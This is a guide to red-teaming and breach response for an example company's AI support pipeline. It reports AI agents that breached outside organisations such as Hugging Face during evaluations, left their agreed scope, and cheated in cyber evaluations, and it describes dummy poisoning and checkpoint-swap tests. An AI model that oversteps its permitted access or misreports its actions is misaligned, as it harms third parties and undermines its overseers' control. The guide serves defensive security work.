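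The company then chooses an attacker to imitate. Thieves used suppliers' credentials at Uber and Cursor, and the company has no reason to prepare for a foreign government, so its tester starts with a copy of the contractor's key. This saves the days the tester would otherwise spend trying to steal one. In later rounds, the tester starts with one engineer's account.

Next, the tester lists every store, machine and account visible with the key and compares the list with the company's inventory. Anything missing from the inventory, such as a forgotten copy of the raw export, is already a finding. The tester then tries to gain further access, one step at a time. For example, OWASP recommends that different people write, review and deploy any change to a model's instructions, so the tester checks whether one account can do all three.

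The tester's evidence should prove each finding with as little data as possible. A file's name, size and time of access are enough to show that the tester could have read it. All the tester's traffic should pass through one machine, where the company records it, so that both sides have the same log. The company can then work out which steps its staff noticed, and how quickly.

After the attempts, the tester removes every file and account that the test created, and the company revokes the test keys itself. The tester should report complete attack routes, such as "contractor's key to raw export in two steps", and state what they did not try. Because a thief could use this report to get in, it needs restricted access and a deletion date like any other sensitive file.

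Engineers then repair the flaws, and the tester repeats each successful attack along with a variation on it. For example, engineers might stop the contractor's key from reading the raw export but leave it able to read last night's backup. A tester who repeated only the original attack would miss the remaining access.

### A test plan for the example company

The company sets a pass condition for each item before the test, because afterwards it would be tempting to count a late or partial alarm as a success.

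| Attempt | What the tester starts with | The company passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Reach raw data | The contractor's key | The key opens only the contractor's sample, and staff get an alert within 15 minutes of an attempt to open anything else |
| Add a marked, harmless record to the training set | A data-cleaning engineer's account | Staff or software find the record, and the account that added it, before the next training job |
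| Swap in a dummy checkpoint | Write access to the test host's storage | The host refuses to load the file and raises an alert |
| Copy out a dummy weight file | A program running on a training machine | The connection closes before the whole file has left |
| Change a test deployment | One engineer's account | No change goes live without a second person's approval, and staff get an alert within 10 minutes of any attempt to bypass it |

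The tester makes two attempts at the second item. In the one that is easier to detect, the tester adds a conversation about an invented product, containing a unique code. Every genuine record has a conversation number from the support archive, so comparing the records with the archive should catch the addition. In the harder one, the tester changes a sentence in an existing staff reply. The conversation number is still valid, so the company would notice the change only if it cleaned the original conversation again and compared the two versions.

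The dummy checkpoint is a small model that answers every question with "This is a test model". The tester also tries an old checkpoint with a valid signature, and the current weights with an altered tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. OWASP points out that a model needs several files besides its weights, including the tokenizer and configuration files, so a company that signs only the weights would fail the tokenizer test.

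The dummy weight file contains 80 megabytes of random numbers, the same size as the company's real adapter, so an attacker could copy it out in about a minute. An alert that someone reads five minutes later would help an investigation but would not prevent the theft, so it does not count as a pass.

In the last attempt, the tester edits the system prompt so that every answer begins with the word "marigold". This makes it easy for anyone to see whether the edit worked, without making false promises to customers, such as a refund.

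Suppose the company fails only the harder version of the second item, because nobody noticed the altered reply. It adds a step that cleans each original conversation again and compares hashes before anyone signs the dataset. At the retest, the tester alters a different reply and also tries to alter the cleaning program, since the new check depends on it.

### Keeping the test away from real data and models

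Testers can run most of the plan on a copy of the pipeline that contains 1,000 invented conversations and a small model. The company should build the copy from the same configuration files as the real pipeline, then compare their permissions. If the copy's permissions are stricter, passing the tests there does not show that the real pipeline is safe.

The contractor's key is harder to test on a copy, because the mistake may exist only in the real store. The company can add an invented conversation to the raw export, with the same permissions as the real ones. If the tester can open it with the key, the key could have opened the real conversations too. A tester who opens a real conversation by accident should stop, tell the company's contact and keep no copy.

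If a marked record reached a real training run, the company would have to retrain the model to remove the record's effect. If the test has to use the real dataset, the company therefore pauses training first. It also adds a filter that stops the training job if it detects the record's code or the altered sentence. After the clean-up, the company checks that the dataset's hash is the same as before the test.

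A backup made during the test may keep the marked record for another 35 days under the company's deletion schedule, and restoring it would put the record back. The filter should therefore stay in place until the company has deleted the last such backup.

### Estimating what the testers missed

If two teams test the same pipeline without talking to each other, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both teams missed. Biologists use the same method, capture–recapture, to count animals.

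Suppose team A finds 12 flaws and team B finds 10, with 6 in common. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16. Team B found 6 of team A's 12, or half. If B is equally good at finding the flaws that A missed, B's 10 flaws are half of the total, so there are about 20 in all and 4 that neither team saw. In general, the estimate is

total = (A's findings × B's findings) ÷ findings in common

The numbers are so small that, from chance alone, the true total could be anywhere from the 16 flaws already found to about 25. The estimate also depends on which reports the company judges to describe the same flaw. If it counts 5 matches instead of 6, the estimate rises to 24, and with 7 it falls to 17.

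A larger error comes from assuming that B is equally likely to find any flaw, whether or not A found it. Some flaws are easy for everybody to find and others are hard for everybody. Suppose the pipeline really has 48 flaws, 8 easy to find and 40 hard.

| | Flaws | Team A finds | Team B finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | 7.2 (90%) | 6.4 (80%) | 5.8 |
| Hard | 40 | 4.8 (12%) | 3.6 (9%) | 0.4 |
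| Total | 48 | 12 | 10 | 6.2 |

On average, the teams would report almost the same numbers as before. The company would estimate that about 4 flaws remained unseen, when the real number was about 32. The easy flaws produce nearly all of the overlap, which makes both teams look more thorough than they are. Flaws that neither team could find have no effect on the estimate. For instance, if both teams usually test websites, neither may think to check the program that cleans the training data.

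The estimate can also be too high. If one team starts with the contractor's key and the other with an engineer's account, they may find different flaws because they looked in different places. A company should give both teams the same starting access but choose teams with different training, and it should usually treat the result as a minimum. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, and a single undiscovered flaw might expose the weights.

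### AI models against a hardened network

A test by two independent teams is expensive, but AI agents could make it much cheaper. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that nobody had planted a way in, unlike in an earlier, weaker test network.

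The network, called Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three separate groups of Windows accounts and computers, for the main business, administrators and researchers. Its defences include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for powerful accounts, and software on each machine that looks for attacks (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). AISI built the network with SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design.

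Each model started on an attacker's computer with a network connection but no account on the company's Windows network. It had to recover the password hash of the research group's main administrator. On Windows, an attacker can often log in with that hash without knowing the password. The models designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the protected services, and built or repaired their own tools.

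| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected breaching the network to take much longer.

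The models had several advantages. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public versions. No human or AI defenders responded to alerts. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it did not work well on the simulated machines. The software also lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their connections as internal, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

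AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and outside experts reviewed the design, yet the network still had an unintended opening. A design review can easily miss errors in carrying out the design.

In other ways, the test was harder than a real attack. The models had no human to guide them, and the network had no careless users or forgotten old machines. AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or human direction could improve the models' results. The network ran entirely on its own machines, while most companies now use cloud services to manage accounts. The example company therefore cannot assume that a model would break into its rented storage in 12 runs out of 12, but it should expect attackers to try.

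### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

In October 2026, a security test of Anthropic ended in a dispute over what the testers had permission to do. Cathedral, a startup founded by former staff of the US government's cost-cutting body DOGE, used AI agents to run the test under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find flaws and follow certain rules.

Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, summarises a draft of Cathedral's report that *The Washington Post* had seen. According to the draft, the agents got in by exploiting flaws in business software from other companies, and found routes to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages in less than 12 hours.

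Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic account records. It said they had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights, and had earlier tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software without success. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off the access that day. Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

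Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules, failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems, and exaggerating what the findings meant for national security. Cathedral replied that it had followed best practice and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the *Post*'s invitation. He thought the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, though the problem is hard for every company.

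Both companies had commercial reasons for their versions of events. Cathedral sells AI security tools, and Anthropic sold shares to the public the following month. The security finding is fairly solid because Anthropic confirmed the access. It is much less clear whether Cathedral stayed within its permission. Judging that requires the programme's exact rules and a complete record of what the agents did, and the two companies disagree about how much Cathedral disclosed.

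A signed agreement for a specific test would have left less to argue about. It could have named the business software, set a stopping point for the agents, and required all their traffic to go through a machine that both sides recorded. It would also have needed the software suppliers' consent for anything that touched their servers, since Anthropic could only give permission for its own accounts and systems.

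### Limits that an AI tester cannot ignore

AI agents can also leave the agreed scope without anyone intending it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during security evaluations. Kelley (2026) reports in *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* that the models had internet access by mistake and that each used a different method. Anthropic had reviewed its models after two OpenAI agents accessed Hugging Face's servers without permission, as Zimmermann (2026) reports in *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies*.

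AISI had a similar incident during a routine cyber evaluation, when its agents took sustained, unapproved action against real people and organisations. The institute later investigated why one model, Claude Mythos 5, had pursued an attack on a software supply chain.

The example company should therefore run the agent on a machine that can reach only the copy of the pipeline, rather than rely on telling the agent which systems to leave alone. The agent's keys expire after a few hours, a person approves any irreversible step, and one switch disconnects the machine. If the agent needs a model on somebody else's servers, the company allows only that one additional connection.

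An agent's own report is weak evidence of what it did. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. *The offensive frontier ai as the attacker*, by the consulting firm Booz Allen, scores AI attackers by network traffic and the logs of the machines they attack, and ignores the models' own reports. The example company can do the same by counting the dummy weight file as stolen only if it arrives at the tester's server with the right hash.

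The agent's trace also needs protection. Cursor's attacker found useful passwords in traces from ordinary coding sessions, and a trace from a successful penetration test would be far more valuable. Using only invented data and temporary keys removes most of this risk.

### Whether a yearly test is enough

Many companies hire penetration testers once a year, partly because a test takes skilled people weeks, but their systems change much more often. If a flaw appears at a random time, the next test is on average six months away with yearly testing and three and a half days away with weekly testing. At $168 a run, weekly tests would cost about $8,700 a year in model use. Staff time for supervising the agent and checking its findings would probably cost more, and the public versions of the models may refuse some of the work.

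Attackers are also improving quickly. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish its weaker network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Eight months later, AISI reported success against a much stronger network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites the institute's February estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can do reliably had doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about sixfold in a year, and newer models have exceeded the projection.

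Criminals can soon use open-weight models in place of a leading developer's. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. They can also be much cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens on the weaker network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI warns that open models may not match the latest jumps in ability as quickly. If they do, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra before the company's next yearly test.

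A yearly test alone is therefore hard to justify for a company whose systems are online and change every month. The example company can run an agent against the copy of its pipeline every week and after every major change, such as a new supplier. It should still hire human testers once a year, because they can try to deceive staff over the telephone, question what a supplier's contract allows, and notice that a refund rule makes no sense. A company with nobody able to supervise an agent would do better to spend its money on keys with narrower permissions and a good human test.

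### What a clean result shows

If the testers find nothing, the company learns only that those testers, with that starting access and in that time, did not get in by the methods they tried. The result also depends heavily on which systems they are allowed to attack. If the agents in Cathedral's test had been allowed to attack only Anthropic's own software, they would have reported several days of failure, and the routes through the business software would still have been open.

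The value of a clean result also depends on how often the tester finds a flaw that exists. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on real software and hardware, where it succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones, the highest level. Suppose the example company thinks its pipeline has a 50% chance of having a serious flaw, and takes 39% as a rough guess at the chance that an agent would find it. After one clean run, the chance that the flaw exists falls only to 38%. With a tester who finds such flaws 90% of the time, it would fall to 9%.

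Five clean runs by the same agent would lower the chance to 8% if the runs were independent. They are not, because a model that misses an attack in one run may miss it again in the others. Adding a different model or a person reduces the risk more than a sixth run.

The company can check the quality of the test by planting one realistic weakness and telling only the test coordinator. If the testers miss it, their failure to find other weaknesses is poor evidence that the pipeline is secure. If they find it, the company knows they looked in at least one of the right places.

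Some problems cannot be ruled out by any penetration test. An intruder may have copied the conversations last year, using a key that has since expired. The training set may already contain 60 poisoned examples that a dishonest contractor added with valid permission. The base model may have a backdoor. Measuring how much training data a stolen copy of the model would reveal requires separate extraction tests.

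### When findings outnumber repairs

An agent can find a flaw in a few hours, but repairing it often takes much longer. Somebody has to confirm that the flaw is real, work out who owns the system, write a fix that does not break anything else, and test again. If the flaw is in a supplier's software, the company has to wait for the supplier.

In November 2026, researchers at Alt Security described flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that suppliers had fixed the five flaws the researchers made public but had yet to fix many of the dozens reported privately. Publicity may have sped up the five repairs, but the researchers may instead have waited for the repairs before publishing.

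Suppose weekly tests find 10 new flaws at the example company and its engineers can repair 6 a week. After a year, 208 flaws remain unrepaired. More testing would only lengthen the list, so the company gains more from repairs that close several attack routes at once. If 30 of the 208 flaws can be exploited only with the contractor's key, limiting that key to approved addresses may block most of those routes in an afternoon. When a supplier is slow to repair its product, the company can switch the product off, as Anthropic did with the affected business software until the suppliers confirmed their repairs.

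Before adding more tests, the company should also consider who can read the results. A list of 208 unfixed flaws would save an intruder months of work, so it belongs in a store that neither the contractor's key nor an ordinary engineer's account can open.

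## Responding to a breach

If an intruder gets into the example company's pipeline, the company has to act before it knows how they got in or what they took. It works in this order:

1. Preserve the evidence by copying logs and taking snapshots of the affected machines.
2. Cut the intruder's access by isolating those machines from the network.
3. Revoke every credential the intruder could have seen.
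4. Establish what the intruder read and what they could have changed.
5. Check the data, the weights and the delivery system for changes.
6. Restore anything altered from clean copies.
7. Notify regulators, customers and anyone else affected.
8. Repeat the attack to check that it no longer works.

The first three steps take minutes or hours, and the next three can take weeks. Legal deadlines start well before the seventh step, so someone should begin drafting the first notice on the first day. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, a NIST guide (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), notes that organisations once usually recovered within a day or two but now often need weeks or months.

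### Revoking keys before the investigation

Suppose an intruder had access to a machine that held 20 keys, and investigators need three days to work out which ones the intruder copied. Replacing all 20 takes two hours and interrupts some work, but waiting gives the intruder three more days to use any they copied.

The intruder may already have the training text, which can take only about a minute to copy. But revoking the keys can still stop the intruder from doing something worse, such as replacing the model, so the company first revokes the keys with write access.

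The argument for waiting is that a sudden cut-off warns the intruder, who may hide or switch to another way in. Some organisations redirect an intruder to an isolated environment to watch what they do. Nelson and colleagues advise discussing this with the legal department first, because the intruder could break into more systems during the delay. A large developer that suspects a government has several ways into its network might reasonably spend a few hours preparing to close them all at once. The example company has little to gain from watching an intruder.

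Revoking a key does not always end the access it gave. A session already open may continue until it expires, and the intruder may have used the key to create another key. The example company therefore ends all open sessions and removes any account or key created since the first sign of the intrusion, unless a staff member can explain it. It issues the new keys from a clean machine, because an intruder who still controls the old machine could read them.

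### Evidence lost in a shutdown

Switching a machine off erases its working memory, including the list of running programs, the open network connections, any decryption keys in use, and malicious code that the intruder never saved to disk. A rented machine may also delete its temporary disk when it stops. The company should therefore leave the machine running, copy the memory and disk if it can do so quickly, and then block the network connections. If a program is deleting files and only switching the machine off will stop it, the company should switch it off, because saving the files matters more than keeping the evidence in memory.

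Routine deletion can destroy evidence too. The example company deletes the text of new chats after 30 days, and an investigation may take longer than that. The company pauses deletion for the affected records only and sets a date to review the pause, so that the breach does not become a reason to keep everything.

The company stores the evidence where none of the affected accounts can access it, and records a hash of each copy and the name of everyone who handles it.

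### Finding out what the intruder could reach

A stolen key's permissions show the most that an intruder could have done with it, and the access log shows what they did. Suppose someone has stolen the labelling contractor's key, which can read a sample of 4,000 conversations and change nothing. If the log shows that the thief opened 1,200 of them, and the thief could not edit the log, the company can treat 1,200 as the number exposed. Otherwise it has to assume that all 4,000 were.

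The company then searches the 1,200 conversations for credentials. If 2% of them originally contained a credential and the scanner removed 96.5% of those, about one is left. Staff can find it by reading all 1,200 conversations, which takes a few days. If the credential gives access to another system, they have to examine that system in the same way.

A breach of a data-cleaning engineer's account would be more worrying, because that account can change the working copy of the training set. The company would treat all 40,000 conversations as possibly altered until it had compared their hashes with the signed list. It would also look for signs of the intruder on machines that nobody had reported as affected. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can leave an intrusion running elsewhere.

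### How a host checks its models and datasets

Hugging Face faced a much larger version of this problem in July 2026, because it stores models and datasets for many other organisations. The intruder was an AI system that OpenAI was testing, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that a malicious dataset had run code on one of its processing machines. The intruder then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

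Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked the exposed credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from reaching another supplier. Other companies can prepare by choosing and testing such a model before they need it.

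Hugging Face reported some findings with more confidence than others. It had "verified clean" its published software packages and its container images, the software bundles from which it starts its machines. For public models, datasets and hosted applications, it made the weaker statement that it had found "no evidence of tampering". It was still assessing whether the intruder had reached partners' or customers' data. The disclosure does not describe how the company compared the hosted files. The company published a fuller, 23-page report later that month, according to Fortune (2026).

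A host can make the comparison in four steps:

1. List every file that the exposed credentials could have changed, and the period in which they worked.
2. Compute each file's hash again and compare it with a record from before the intrusion, kept where the intruder could not write.
3. Ask the owners to confirm any changes made under their names during that period.
4. Download the files from outside, as a user would, and compare those copies too.

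Hugging Face's storage suits this method because it keeps a history of changes and a hash of each large file. Checking only a sample would not be enough, because if an intruder had replaced one file out of a million, a random check of 1% of the files would miss it 99 times out of 100.

The third step is necessary because a thief with an owner's token can upload a new version in the normal way, and its hash will match the host's records. Hugging Face advised users to replace their tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. Owners who kept their own copy of a model can also compare it with the hosted one.

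### Whether the model can stay in service

The company can decide what to do with the running model before the investigation ends.

| Finding | Can the model stay in service? | What the company does first |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder read data | Yes | Replaces any credentials in the data and identifies the customers affected |
| The intruder read weights | Usually | Checks every refund against the order record, outside the model, and watches for attacks prepared on the stolen copy |
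| The intruder may have altered data | Only if training ended before the earliest possible alteration | Pauses training and compares the dataset with its signed hashes |
| The intruder may have altered weights or the delivery system | No | Switches to a verified copy on clean machines, or sends questions to staff |

If several findings apply, the company follows the strictest one. It also starts with the strictest one when it does not yet know which applies.

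Taking a model out of service after its weights are stolen makes sense only if the thief could use the copy to find attacks that the live system cannot withstand, since the thief would still have the copy. In that case, the company could remove the model's ability to issue refunds and let it keep answering questions.

If the intruder may have altered the data before or during training, the company needs another model. It can return to an earlier version, or use the one it trained on dialogues generated from its help pages, after checking that the intruder could not have altered that one as well.

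Shutting down a model is justified if its weights or delivery system may have been changed, even if that is fairly unlikely. Suppose staff can answer the 3,300 daily questions for $3 each, or about $10,000 a day, and an altered model could approve $100,000 in false refunds a day. Shutting the model down is then worthwhile if the chance that it was altered is above 10%. A hospital that relied on a model might face greater harm from a shutdown, and would need a tested fallback before a breach.

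The shutdown can be short if the company has good records. Computing the hash of an 80-megabyte adapter takes about a second. The company also has to check the base model, the tokenizer, the system prompt and the software that delivers the answers.

### Restoring a training run

The example company can repeat its fine-tuning, but a developer that trains a large model from scratch would lose much more by starting again.

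Suppose a developer has a 30-day training run and saves a checkpoint at the end of every fifth day. An intruder alters the training data on day 12, and the developer finds the change on day 30. The day-15 checkpoint may already contain the effects, so the developer restores the original data, loads the day-10 checkpoint and repeats days 11 to 30. That is 20 of the 30 days, or two thirds of the computing. With 1,000 chips at $5 an hour each, this costs $2.4 million.

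Saving checkpoints every day would have reduced the repeated work only from 20 days to 19. Checking the data's hashes every day would have helped much more. If the developer had found the change on day 13, it would have repeated three days at a cost of $360,000.

When training first used the altered records matters more than when they were altered. If the developer has a reliable record of the order in which the run read its data, it may find that the run first read the altered records on day 22. The day-20 checkpoint is then clean, and the developer has to repeat only 10 days of training.

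When nobody knows the date of the alteration, the developer can compare the altered records with dated backups or lists of hashes. If it has a backup or list for each of the 30 days and the change stayed in place once made, it can start with the middle day and halve the range each time, finding the date in at most five comparisons. Hashes for the example company's 40,000 conversations take up about 1.3 megabytes, so the company could keep a list for every day without keeping extra copies of the text.

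Without dated copies, the developer has to assume that the intruder altered the data as soon as they could. For example, if the first sign of the intruder is on day 7 and the logs rule out earlier access, the developer restarts from day 5.

| What the developer can establish | Restart from | Computing repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Training first used the altered records on day 22 | Day 20 | 10 days (33%) |
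| The alteration happened on day 12 | Day 10 | 20 days (67%) |
| The alteration happened on day 7 or later | Day 5 | 25 days (83%) |
| Nothing about the date | The beginning | 30 days (100%) |

Testing the checkpoints for bad behaviour cannot replace this dating, because some poison, like that in Clarke and colleagues' experiments, has no visible effect until the model also trains on clean data. Unlearning is not a reliable substitute for a restart.

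The developer also has to check that the intruder did not alter the chosen checkpoint. Resuming training properly requires the training program's saved state as well as the weights, so the developer has to check the saved state file too. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking backups before using them, then checking the restored system before it goes live. The developer should repair the original flaw before reconnecting anything, or the intruder may return the same way.

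If the example company discovers an alteration after its backups have expired, it can rebuild the training set from the support archive, using its list of conversation numbers. This works only if the intruder could not change the archive or the list.

### Who has to be told, and when

Several deadlines may apply to the same breach. Those below were in force in December 2026, except where the table gives a later date.

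| Rule | What triggers it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, notice to the regulator | A personal-data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after the controller becomes aware of it, where feasible |
| GDPR, notice to the people affected | A breach likely to put them at high risk | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | Usually 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; probably from December 2027 |
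| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| California's data-breach law | Theft of certain unencrypted personal information | 30 days after discovery, to the people affected |
| California's frontier AI law | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The GDPR's definition of a breach includes loss and unauthorised alteration of personal data, so an intruder who changes customers' conversations can trigger the duty to notify without copying anything. A supplier must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. The controller can send an incomplete first notice and add the missing details later, but it must give reasons if it misses the 72-hour deadline.

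If someone stole a raw export with names, addresses and pasted passwords, the example company would almost certainly have to notify customers as well as the regulator. The cleaned training set poses less risk, but the company treats it as personal data and would normally report its theft. The company can use the list of conversation numbers to identify which customers to contact, even though their names are no longer in the text. If someone steals the weights, the company can include its extraction-test results in the notice to show how much a thief is likely to recover.

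The Digital Omnibus would extend the deadline for notifying the regulator from 72 to 96 hours and focus the duty on higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council wants companies to report through national portals instead of the single EU portal the Commission proposed. The 72-hour deadline applies until the institutions agree on a change.

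The AI Act's reporting rules do not cover the example company's support model. Article 73 will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, is postponed to December 2027 for one main group of these systems. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but the postponed sections include the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty probably has little practical effect before then.

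Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must already report serious incidents without undue delay under Article 55. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives its signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when they learn or reasonably suspect that their model was involved. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the response so far. Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report with an analysis of the cause within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

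It is not yet clear how strictly the Commission will enforce these duties. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by late November.

The United States has no general federal deadline for private companies to report a data breach, so the rules depend largely on where the affected people live. California's data-breach law covers, for example, a name together with a driving licence number, or an email address together with its password. A company that has to notify more than 500 Californians must also send a copy of the notice to the state's attorney general within 15 days of telling them. New York allows 30 days for telling people.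 Texas allows 60 days, but requires notice to its attorney general within 30 days if the breach affects at least 250 residents.

Whether a company meets such a deadline can depend on the date from which it is counted. Uber filed its notices with state attorneys general 28 days after it confirmed that the intruder had read personal data, but 32 days after Fireworks first warned it. Some state laws also allow extra time, for instance when the police ask for a delay.

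California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. European rules could therefore require a developer to report a theft within five days even when this Californian law does not require a report.

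### Testing the repair

Before the company closes the incident, a tester repeats the intruder's route on the restored system, first with the revoked keys and then with new ones that have the same permissions. If the route fails with the revoked keys but works with the new ones, the company has locked out this intruder without fixing the weakness.

The test should also measure how quickly staff react. Hugging Face's intruder was active over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The example company can run its test on a Saturday night and time how long staff take to revoke the key. It should also set an alert for any later attempt to log in with the stolen keys, which would show that somebody still has a copy.
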